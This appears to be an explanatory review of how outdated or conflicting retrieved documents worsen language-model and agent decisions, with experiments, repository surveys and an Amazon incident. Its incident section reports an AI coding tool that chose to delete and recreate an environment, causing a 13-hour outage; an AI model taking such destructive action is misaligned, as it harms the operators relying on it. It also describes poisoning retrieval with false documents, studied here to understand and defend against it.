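# When retrieved organizational knowledge makes agent decisions worse than no retrieval

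## Retrieval, organizational documents and the no-retrieval baseline

A large language model produces text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Its developers stop collecting that text at a date called the training cutoff, and the information stored in the model's weights is not updated after that. A model can therefore answer many questions about tax law or Python and still be wrong about last month's change to either. It usually has no information about a particular company's internal systems, because the documents describing them were never in the training text.

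Retrieval is the usual remedy. Software finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model can use when it produces its next words. This combination is often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can greatly improve accuracy without changing the model's weights. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested a small model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The model got 42.3% right with no documents and 98.6% with reference articles that contained the answers. When facts in those articles were altered, the score fell to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

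This can happen inside an organization without anyone tampering with anything. For example, a rule changes but the page describing the old rule stays in the wiki. Yang and colleagues list outdated content, typing mistakes and badly scanned text among the errors that ordinary knowledge bases build up.

Results about question answering don't automatically carry over to agents, because agents act on what they retrieve and get feedback on their actions. A question-answering system typically retrieves documents, answers and stops, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model searches, runs a command, looks at the output and chooses the next step. An outdated page can therefore lead an agent to delete a table, rather than just write a wrong sentence. But if an outdated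 instruction makes a command fail or a test break, the agent may notice and try something else, so the error sometimes wastes only a few minutes.

### How documents reach an agent

Agents get much organizational knowledge through search. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a search across the apps a company has connected, such as Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub, so an approved policy and a chat message about it may appear in the same results. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems using a knowledge base. Teams upload their runbooks (written procedures for handling an incident) and architecture notes to it, and add the addresses of wiki pages and public product documentation. Once a source is indexed, the agent can use it in every later investigation. Agents can also get API documentation, which tells programmers how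 to call a piece of software, through search or by opening the page with a tool.

Microsoft's *Upload Knowledge Documents* acknowledges that runbooks "go stale". Its remedy is for the agent to write up the fixes it discovers and save them to the same knowledge base, but those write-ups will age too.

Coding agents load instruction files without searching for them. Codex reads AGENTS.md before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, or AGENTS.md by default if the project has no CLAUDE.md. These files typically contain build commands, naming conventions and "always do X" rules.

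Skills are stored procedures that an agent loads in stages. In the open format Agent Skills, the agent sees only each skill's name and description at startup. Anthropic puts these in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The agent reads the skill's full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens any bundled scripts or reference files as needed. It therefore decides whether to read the instructions based on the description, which can stay accurate long after the skill's steps have stopped working.

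Memory consists of notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and opens the detailed notes only when they are needed.

An outdated wiki page can do harm only when a search returns it, whereas an outdated line in an instruction file can do harm in any session, because it is included in the context of every one, relevant or not, until somebody deletes it.

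### Outdated documents, version mismatches and conflicting sources

An outdated document was correct when written but no longer applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives a medical example. Guidelines once recommended beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Later guidance withdrew or narrowed this advice. A hospital protocol from before the change is a genuine document by a competent author, but its validity interval, the period during which its content applies, has ended.

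In a version mismatch, the document is correct but describes a different version of the tool or process than the one in use. For example, Python's current documentation describes `itertools.batched`, which was added in version 3.12. If an agent reads that page and uses the function in code for a server still running version 3.10, the program will fail when it tries to import the function. A rule of always preferring the latest document would make this error more likely, because the page is too new for the server.

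Conflicting sources are documents that give incompatible answers to the same question. In *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), an agent stores a sentence saying that the cyclist Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe and later stores one saying that he plays for TotalEnergies. Both stay in the store, and a search for Sagan's team can return both. Contamination is the presence of a current and an outdated version of one fact in the same retrieved set. Sources can also conflict when neither is outdated, for example when a user's personal rules for a coding agent disagree with a project's rules. Anthropic warns that Claude Code, given contradictory instructions, "may pick one arbitrarily".

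Retrieved documents can make answers worse without an adversary. Many papers describe attackers who plant false documents for a model to find, and the effect on the answer can look much the same, but the defences differ. Checking who wrote a document and how it got there may catch a planted one, but an outdated policy passes that check because the right department wrote it and put it in the right folder. The altered articles in *RAGStress* fall between these cases. A language model wrote the alterations, and Yang and colleagues intend the false ones to represent, among other things, a value that nobody removed after a policy change. They have the fluent, authoritative look of an old page. But a superseded rule was often in the model's training text, perhaps on thousands of pages, while a newly invented falsehood probably never was, so a model may well accept the old rule more readily.

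Irrelevant documents lack the answer rather than supplying a wrong one, so a model can in principle fall back on what it learned in training. Murshed scores the two cases separately, counting a search result as "stale" if it concerns the right fact but gives an old value, and as a "miss" if it concerns the wrong fact.

### Why similarity search ignores validity

One might expect the search system to leave outdated pages behind. Ordinary similarity search can't, because of how it measures a match. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. Microsoft describes the index behind its 365 Copilot assistant in these terms. The query gets a vector as well, and the software ranks passages by a measure such as the cosine similarity between query q and document d:

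sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The formula has no term for a date or for whether anyone has repealed document d. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) describes classical vector search as treating relevance as semantic similarity alone, which doesn't change once an item has its embedding. When a committee replaces a policy, the text of the old policy stays the same, so its vector and its similarity to any given question do too.

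A question about Sagan's present team cannot name the team, and both stored sentences name Sagan, so they match the question about equally well. Murshed measured the effect on 468 real facts that had changed over time. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions, and BM25, an older method based on shared words, did so for 59.2%. With about two values per fact on average, random choice would give roughly the same result. Dates in the question don't necessarily help. In an example from *TEMPS* (2026), someone asks who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017, and two passages look relevant although only one covers the right years.

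The obvious fix is to account for age in the score. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* gives a small worked example with two items, one with a similarity of 0.970 and an age of 55, the other with a similarity of 0.900 and an age of 5. Each similarity is multiplied by a freshness weight that halves every 30 units of time. The weights are 0.281 and 0.891, so the final scores are about 0.27 and 0.80, and the newer item ranks first.

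But a document's age is only a proxy for whether it still applies. A ten-year-old safety rule may still be in force, while last month's price list may have lapsed yesterday. Often the system doesn't have the document's age, only the date it copied the document. *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that a knowledge base nobody refreshes "becomes a source of wrong answers over time" and recommends tracking ingestion timestamps. These can identify an old copy of a page that has since changed, but not a page that nobody has corrected since 2022, because it gets a new timestamp whenever the software ingests it again.

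### The no-retrieval baseline

The no-retrieval baseline is how the same model or agent performs on the same task without the retrieved material. Accounts of failures seldom include it. Amazon, for example, linked one outage to advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Such an account can show that the page was outdated, that the agent read it and that the advice was bad, but not what the agent would have advised without the page. The advice might have been the same, because training text also contains old rules, and it may contain little but the old version of a rule that changed recently.

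Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models about medical recommendations that had recently reversed, without supplying any documents. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.90, so the weakest model missed about four questions in ten. If it had made the same errors after reading an outdated page, they would have seemed attributable to the page. The study's main measure, the poisoning rate, therefore counts an item as harmed only if the model answered it correctly without retrieval.

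A system can also make many errors when given outdated material and still do far better than it would with nothing. In one of Murshed's set-ups, Qwen2.5 14B received current statements mixed with their outdated predecessors, without dates, and answered only 32.7% of questions correctly. Without the store, it answered 8.8% correctly.

A model's score without retrieval depends largely on whether it could have known the answer. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing retrieval from a small model cut correctness from 0.58 to 0.22 on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a standard question-answering test. In *TEMPO* (2026), which tests questions that depend on time, Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without retrieval, and every retriever tested lowered the score, one of them by 3.5 points. Questions about a company's escalation contacts presumably resemble the first case, since training on public text would not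 reveal them, while questions about popular software libraries may be closer to the second.

An agent without retrieval can still gather information with its other tools. A coding agent without access to the wiki, for example, can list the files, read the source code and run the tests. Its baseline may be well above that of a model answering from memory, so an experiment has to state which tools the agent keeps. Working without retrieval is also an option in operation. AWS recommends that when retrieval fails, an agent continue with the model's own knowledge and tell the user so.

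### Five conditions for an experiment

An experimenter can give the model nothing, the current document, the outdated document, both, or an irrelevant document. Which of these to compare depends on the research question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Current document against nothing | What is retrieval worth when it works? |
| Outdated document against nothing | Does the outdated document do more harm than having no document? |
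| Outdated against current document | How much depends on the content being out of date, with format and length held equal? |
| Both against current document alone | What does it cost to leave the old version in the store? |
| Both against nothing | Is a store that contains old versions still worth searching? |
| Irrelevant document against nothing | Does extra text do harm whatever its content? |

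A study needs a no-retrieval condition to show that retrieval made an agent's decisions worse than they would have been without it. Comparing only outdated documents with current ones will confirm the expected result that current ones are better.

Tests also need to include the current document, since a model that fails with an old page might be bad at using documents generally. Ahmed and colleagues ruled this out for six open models on 87 medical questions. When given up-to-date documents in the same format as the outdated ones, the models corrected 97–100% of their earlier errors and kept all their correct answers. *TEMPO* has a similar control. When the experimenters supplied the correct documents directly, the score rose to 80.5, above the baseline of 77.3, so the problem was the documents the retrievers had found, not retrieval itself.

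"Both" can mean different mixtures, and the proportions matter. One old page beside one new page is a different test from the mixed condition in *RAGStress*, where about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted. Yang and colleagues usefully hold the rest of the set-up constant. They store every version of every article in a single index and use a filter at query time to control which versions the search can return, so the search method and the prompt don't change.

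Differences in the prompt can distort a comparison between retrieval and a no-retrieval baseline. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 37 distinct questions about well-known people and places. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no context and 77.6% with clean retrieved passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It knew most of the answers, but it followed its instruction to answer only from the context. In the runs without context, that instruction would have made no sense, so the model was told to answer from its own knowledge. Some of the difference between the conditions may therefore come from the instruction and not from the documents. The same problem arises when a test of an outdated document uses a prompt that orders the model to follow the document, but the baseline prompt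 omits that order.

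## Incident reports and surveys of outdated documents in use

### The Amazon retail incident

In a March 2026 statement written mainly to correct press reports, Amazon mentioned that one of several recent outages in its online store involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from "an outdated internal wiki".

The coverage Amazon objected to began with the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. It quoted a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (one fault disrupts a great deal) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. According to Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times also reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes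 before the meeting.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It describes the cause of that one incident as "unrelated to AI", saying that an engineering team made a user error and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions.

Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" but admitted that the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. These statements are consistent if "cause" means the missing safeguard, since after an outage an operations team will usually ask why one person's mistake could do so much damage, whoever suggested it. By Amazon's own account, though, the outdated wiki and the tool were both part of the chain of events. Amazon had little reason to invent that detail, because it was arguing that AI was not to blame, although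 an old wiki page is also easier for the company to blame than a product it wants its engineers to use.

There is no good basis for blaming an outdated page for Amazon's much larger outage in early March, when its website and app were down for nearly six hours and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, also reported for Fortune. Roytburg lists the outage among four serious incidents in one week, under a headline attributing the website crash to the wiki advice. But neither her article nor Amazon's statement identifies which of the incidents involved the wiki, and Amazon calls them separate and unrelated.

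Amazon has not published the wiki page, the advice or the name of the tool. The word "inferred" could mean that the page plainly set out an old procedure, or that the tool drew a conclusion that even the old page did not support. It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent, because Amazon's statement refers to "an AI tool" while Roytburg quotes the same post as referring to "an agent". Either way, a person read the advice and acted on it.

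Amazon also has not said what the tool would have advised without the wiki page, or what the engineer would have done without the tool. The engineer might have searched the wiki and read the same page. In that case the AI added nothing to the error, unless the page had an old date or a warning that the tool's answer left out.

Counting AI-related outages would be a poor way to measure how often outdated documentation misleads agents, because some outages may have other causes. The Financial Times also described a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator at Amazon Web Services in December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Nothing in the account suggests that an outdated document was involved.

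### Outdated lines in real repositories

Cases from public software projects are less dramatic but better documented, because version history records when the code changed and when, if ever, someone corrected the text describing it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, traced several outdated instruction files. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, a skill file for agents still listed the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. In the Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers eventually fixed both files.

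Some outdated lines remain in instruction files even when people edit those files. The instruction file for pyflow, a program-analysis framework, gave a command for running one group of tests. The command stopped working in July 2026, when the tests moved to another folder, but it stayed in the file through two later edits. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) reports similar lines in two other projects, which remained through 4 and 13 edits. A recent modification date on an instruction file is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reread all of it.

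These histories show that agents working in the repositories could have received wrong instructions on particular days, but not whether any agent did or what happened next.

### How many projects have instruction files

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) counted instruction files in 22,854 public GitHub repositories. These were all the repositories GitHub's search returned with at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. Among the 89 most popular repositories, the share was 59.6%.

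Checking for a file name leaves little room for error, but it misses files in subfolders and other formats. Counting the other formats that Zarzycki listed raises the share to 29.1%. The choice of projects is a bigger limitation, because less popular projects and private company code may look quite different.

The census's figures on content are less reliable because language models split the files into 341,852 statements, about 57 per project, and labelled each one. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but only 43–50% of the time on its subject. By the models' count, 74.0% of directives come with no reason. An old rule such as "don't upgrade this library" is much easier to retire if the file also records which bug made the upgrade unsafe.

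Estimates of how often people revise these files vary widely. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first version. The populations differ, and popular open-source projects have many contributors who might notice a mistake, so the company figure is probably the better guide to an organization's internal files. An unrevised file may still be correct if the things it describes haven't changed either.

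### How often the files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for instruction files that mention code that no longer exists. They used DOCER, a checker originally built for wikis and READMEs (the introductory pages of software projects). DOCER extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code, then searches for it in the code from when the instruction file first appeared and in the current code. It counts a name as outdated if it appears only in the earlier version, and discards names that appear in neither.

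It flagged at least one name in 82 of 356 randomly chosen repositories (23.0%). Among those 82, the median was one flagged name and the maximum was 20. One flagged name was a function, `runDAGs`, that a project had apparently renamed while rewriting its user interface.

The 23.0% figure includes false alarms and misses some genuine cases. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 ambiguous. The false alarms were often ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. If flags are about equally reliable across repositories, at least about 15% of the repositories had a genuine case. The method misses any outdated name that someone added in a later edit of the file, and every outdated statement that doesn't name a piece of code. Treude and Baltes call their result "a feasibility signal rather than a precise prevalence".

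A larger study, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), followed in November. It examined two kinds of statement about how a project's code is organized. Path claims name folders or files, and the researchers checked whether each one existed. Dependency rules limit which other parts or outside libraries each part of the code may use. A language model converted these rules from English into a testable form, and one of the researchers reviewed every conversion. An ordinary program then searched the code for violations.

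| Statements checked | Flagged by the program | Confirmed on human review | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of code elements that had disappeared (Treude and Baltes) | 230 of 18,048 (1.3%) | 32 of 50 sampled | about 0.8% |
| Paths that did not exist (Ghimire and Damian) | 2,182 of 41,090 (5.3%) | 76 of 180 sampled | 2.2% |
| Paths that had existed and then disappeared (Ghimire and Damian) | 445 of 41,090 (1.1%) | 30 of 32 sampled | about 1.0% |
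| Dependency rules already broken when written (Ghimire and Damian) | 51 of 184 (28%) | 33 of 51 | 18% |

The estimates of 0.8% and 1.0% come from multiplying the flagged share by the confirmed share. Roughly one checkable reference in a hundred had once been correct but no longer was. The two estimates are close, even though the studies used different checkers on different kinds of statement.

Even when few references are flagged, many projects can be affected. Treude and Baltes had about 51 usable references per repository, and 23.0% of repositories had at least one flag. Ghimire and Damian had a median of nine path claims per project, and 6.8% of projects contained a path that had gone out of date. Part of this gap exists because Treude and Baltes could check more statements per project.

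An estimated 56% of the wrong paths had never been correct. Some named folders that a team had planned but never built, and others named files that seemed to be invented. These paths may mislead an agent just as outdated ones would, but a system that looks only for outdated text would miss them. READMEs, which people write mainly for other people, had an estimated error rate of 3.5%, so instruction files don't seem unusually error-prone.

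Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% went out of date. Developers fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days by the end of the study. A path that nobody corrects at once tends to stay wrong, so the share of outdated paths may well rise as these young files age.

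The 18% figure for dependency rules is likely an underestimate, since a check of 40 rules that had passed found 5 with violations the program had missed. But in most of the confirmed cases, the offending code was older than the rule. One project forbids a certain data-handling package in its business code, which already imported that package 107 times when someone wrote the rule. Another tells agents not to use a library because "we are actively removing it", and the number of violations there fell from 132 to 74. Such rules often describe the code a team wants to have, so an agent that treated them as outdated and copied the existing code would be working against the migration. A mismatch between a document and the code does not by itself show which one the agent should follow.

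All these figures come from public software projects, where a program can compare the text with the code. A refund policy or an emergency contact list has no code to compare it with, so someone has to know the current rule or find the newer document that replaced it. None of these surveys sampled runbooks, policies or wikis like the one that misled the tool at Amazon.

### From outdated text to worse decisions

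The surveys count outdated text whether or not an agent uses it, so the 23.0% of repositories with flagged names is not an estimate of how often agents make bad decisions. An agent fixing a spelling mistake on a login page, for example, has no reason to run an outdated test command. In experiments with three real outdated lines, Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents acted on one line in nearly every run and never acted on another.

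Incident reports have the opposite bias because they begin with a failure. Nobody writes a post-mortem when a wiki page helps an engineer avoid an outage. The Amazon case is good evidence that an outdated document can contribute to a real outage through an AI tool's advice, but it can't show how often this happens.

Neither the surveys nor the incident reports include a no-retrieval baseline. A company that keeps records of its agents' work could often add one after an incident. It could restore the system to its state before the failure and repeat the original request with and without the outdated page. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, it would need to do this several times for each condition. If the bad advice appeared about equally often in both sets, removing the page would not have prevented it.

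## Experiments that give a model an outdated document

Experiments that ask a model the same questions with and without an outdated document provide a baseline that incident reports and surveys lack. Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, using real rules that had changed, whereas most earlier experiments used documents that had never been true.

### Earlier studies with false documents

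A context-memory conflict is a clash between a document and what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from a conflict between two retrieved documents. The usual method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a document that answered a question and replaced the name that was the answer with a different one, which *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) calls entity substitution. Models ignored the altered document and kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues tried fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed those about 96% of the time.

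Both percentages come from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which attributes the difference to coherence. If someone changes only the name, the rest of the passage still describes the original person, and a model can detect the mismatch. That is plausible, although the models also changed a lot between 2021 and 2024. An outdated document should be at least as coherent as a fluent fabricated one, since every sentence in it was once true.

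In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) came close to measuring a poisoning rate. They looked separately at questions where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 61% of these cases and Claude Opus in 31%. When only the document was right, both models used it about 90% of the time. A model can therefore resist wrong documents more often without making less use of correct ones.

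*HoH* (2025) studies outdated information rather than false information. Its large set of questions includes labels for both current and outdated answers and evidence.

### The 317 reversals

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which an official recommendation or rule had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a short document supporting each answer. The documents come from official sources that carry dates.

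The paper gives the template for these documents but doesn't print a complete item. One of the legal changes it mentions is the end of the *Chevron* doctrine. For four decades US courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Filling in the template with that case gives an item roughly like this:

| Part of the item | Illustrative wording |
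|---|---|
| Question | Should a US court defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law? |
| Current answer | No, the court must decide for itself what the law means. |
| Superseded answer | Yes, if the agency's reading is reasonable. |
| Outdated document | Retrieved documentation from 2019: Defer to the agency's reading if it is reasonable. |
| Current document | Retrieved documentation from 2024: Interpret the law independently. |

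The model answers in two or three sentences, and GPT-4o classifies the answer as current, superseded or unclear. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the final human labels 92.5% of the time, but only 84% on platform policy.

As a formula, where E is the set of questions a model gets right without retrieval and |E| is their number, the poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[answer to question i with the outdated document ≠ current answer], summed over the questions i in E.

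The bracketed term is 1 when the model fails or gives an unclear answer, and 0 otherwise. For example, Qwen-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own. In one condition, it failed 39 of those 51 when given the outdated document, a poisoning rate of 76%.

This measure can overstate the harm a little. A model that was right by luck may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt, and the formula counts only changes for the worse. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which tests questions about documents that change over time, even adding the correct document turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 5.5% of items. Ahmed and colleagues report no test with an irrelevant document, but the failures suggest that the document's content mattered. In one test, Llama-8B (Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters)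 gave the superseded answer on 32 of the 35 questions it failed.

### How much the prompt matters

The best-controlled comparison used medical questions and varied two parts of the prompt. The header above the document either gave only its year or also called it the "most current" documentation. The prompt also either let the model decide what to do with the document or told it to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

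| Prompt | Llama-8B poisoning rate | Qwen-7B poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral header, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" header, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral header, instruction to follow | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" header, instruction to follow | 66% | 76% |

The first row is closest to an ordinary search result, and in that condition the models lost about a third of their correct answers. With the neutral header, adding the instruction made each model fail 19 more questions and corrected no wrong answers. The "most current" label made little difference when the instruction was present. Without the instruction, the label sharply raised Qwen-7B's rate but had no clear effect on Llama-8B's.

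The 30% and 37% figures are better evidence of misplaced trust than the higher ones, because a model explicitly told to prefer the document over its own knowledge is doing what the user asked when it follows the document. That instruction also makes sense for many company systems, where the model has no other way to learn the company's policy.

The same instruction works very well when the document is current. The 97–100% repair rate described earlier comes from the medical questions, where the prompt included both the "most current" header and the instruction to follow the document. The paper doesn't report how often models use current documents under the neutral prompt, so it can't show which wording gives better results overall.

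The widely quoted range of 17–91% across domains also comes from the strongest prompt. The table below compares those figures with the neutral-prompt results available for the two smaller models. "Follow" means the "most current" header plus the instruction.

| Domain | Llama-8B, neutral | Llama-8B, follow | Qwen-7B, neutral | Qwen-7B, follow | Llama-70B, follow | Qwen-72B, follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
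| Medicine | 30% | 66% | 37% | 76% | 91% | 85% |
| Law | 17% | 20% | 44% | 62% | 35% | 61% |
| Software | 16% | 29% | 29% | 35% | 17% | 25% |
| Platform policy | 15% | 42% | 41% | 54% | 41% | 41% |

Medicine is the extreme case. Under the neutral prompt, Llama-8B lost only about one in six of its correct answers in the other three domains. Many of these groups are small (Llama-70B's 17% in software is 7 of 42 questions), so modest differences between them don't mean much. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones in medicine but better in software, so size did not consistently protect a model.

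The paper doesn't explain why software is more resistant. It may be because programmers write a lot about functions they have stopped using, so the training text contains many explicit warnings against the old answer. If so, the resistance may not extend to a company's internal software, which people rarely discuss in public.

Models are also less accurate about recent changes without retrieval. On 33 medical reversals that had happened years before training, the 12 models answered 88–100% of questions correctly without retrieval, compared with the 61–90% mentioned earlier for recent reversals. The two sets use different questions, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. But when an organization has just changed a rule, the model's knowledge of it is probably at its weakest, even if the rule is public.

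Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of questions correctly, depending on the domain. Adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't state the prompt for this test. Its standard poisoning condition includes the instruction to follow the document, so this test probably did too, and the 89% should not be compared with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt.

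### The same document on two dates

An outdated document differs from a current one in content as well as in validity. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old rule had stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document, question and two answer options twice, and changed only the date on which it was supposed to answer. In the *Chevron* example, the 2019 document supports the right answer if the date is 2020 and the wrong one if it is 2025.

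The applicability gap measures how much the model responds to this change:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

Here R is the share of trials in which the model chooses the old answer. The score is 1 for a model that always chooses the old answer while the rule applies and never afterwards, and 0 for a model that ignores the date.

In a second version of the test, the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. None of the prompts used to produce these figures told the model to follow the document.

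| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 items and Llama-70B on 7. With a stated end date, Qwen-72B switched on all 50, whether the date was in a sentence or a table. Llama-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The smaller models improved much less.

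The low scores for dates alone have more than one possible cause. The prompt contains no sign that the rule changed, so the model has to recall the change and roughly when it happened. It may lack that information or fail to use it. A model that picked the current answer on both dates would also score 0, although the outdated document would never mislead it. The result does show that putting a year on each document and today's date in the prompt is a weak safeguard.

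Dates seem to help more when no document conflicts with the model's memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four models gave an outdated fact even though other prompts could draw out the newer one. Adding a date to the question produced the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The comparison with the document experiments is loose because the questions and models were different.

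The near-perfect scores with a stated end date are encouraging, but the task is easy. The model has to compare two dates and, if the document has expired, choose the other of two options, which it can do without knowing the new rule. An employee's question to a company assistant doesn't come with two options, so a model that correctly rejects the old policy still needs to find the new one. Someone also has to have recorded the end date. And in a related test, the smaller models often followed documents they had separately labelled as superseded or uncertain, so recognizing that a document may be outdated doesn't always stop a model from following it.

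### Tracing the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the date affects the answer. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called the internal state at that position, and each layer of the model updates these states. Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one state from the first run into the same layer and position in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied state carried information that the answer depends on.

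In this case the two prompts differed only in the date of the question. The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the old and the current answer. Each extra point in favor of one answer multiplies its odds over the other by about 2.7. Copying the state at the question's date from the "still valid" prompt into the "outdated" prompt moved the difference towards the old answer by 7.8 points in Llama-70B and 23.1 in Qwen-72B. As a control, they copied the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, and the difference moved by less than 0.05 points.

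The large shift is not very surprising, because the copying took place at the very start of the network, where the state holds little besides the date. Copying that state is much like retyping the date in the prompt. Changing the date in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect (7.78 and 23.07 points).

Most of the effect reached the position where the model produces its answer by layer 39 of 80 in Llama-70B and layer 63 of 80 in Qwen-72B. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, contributed first. Some of the same attention components also helped the models compare two dates without a document, and check whether a number was above a threshold. The models therefore seem to handle expiry dates with general comparison mechanisms, and there is no evidence of a dedicated detector for outdated rules.

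The experiment shows how models succeed, not why they follow outdated documents, because it used only items (up to 20 per model) where the model already preferred the right answer on each date. Attempts to reverse actual failures in the smaller models mostly did not work. Copying internal states from a run without the outdated document into a run with it restored a preference for the current answer in 1 of 39 cases for Qwen-7B and 2 of 37 for Llama-8B. Pushing Qwen-7B's internal states in a direction associated with current answers corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers, no better than pushing them in random directions.

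### Tests on newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the study with newer models. Several other studies tested newer models with false or conflicting documents, and the results depended heavily on both the instruction and the kind of document.

Jeripity Venkata put one invented sentence, such as a false statement about who directed a film, before a question and gave no instruction about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rates fell to 8% and 6% on a subset of 100 questions. These models could often give their own answer, but by default they accepted what the prompt said. These percentages include questions the models couldn't answer alone, so they are not poisoning rates. But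 in a variant that reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched its answer on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

Telling a model to trust itself worked much less well in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). They told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge but still showed it a passage. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model, 71.8% when it contradicted the model implausibly, and 33.7% when it contradicted the model plausibly. The plausible passages came from datasets of real conflicting sources, whereas Jeripity Venkata's false sentences used randomly chosen names and were sometimes absurd. An old company policy looks far more like the plausible passages. However, the questions had more than one acceptable answer, so an answer counted as wrong only differs from the model's original view and may be defensible.

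Retrieval can greatly help or hurt the same model under the same instruction. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told models that the context might be misleading and that they should put factual accuracy first. On questions written about specific paragraphs, supplying the right paragraph raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 31.2% to 94.2%. On another set, where the researchers had swapped the answers in the text, the model's score fell from 91.5% without context to 42.0% with it.

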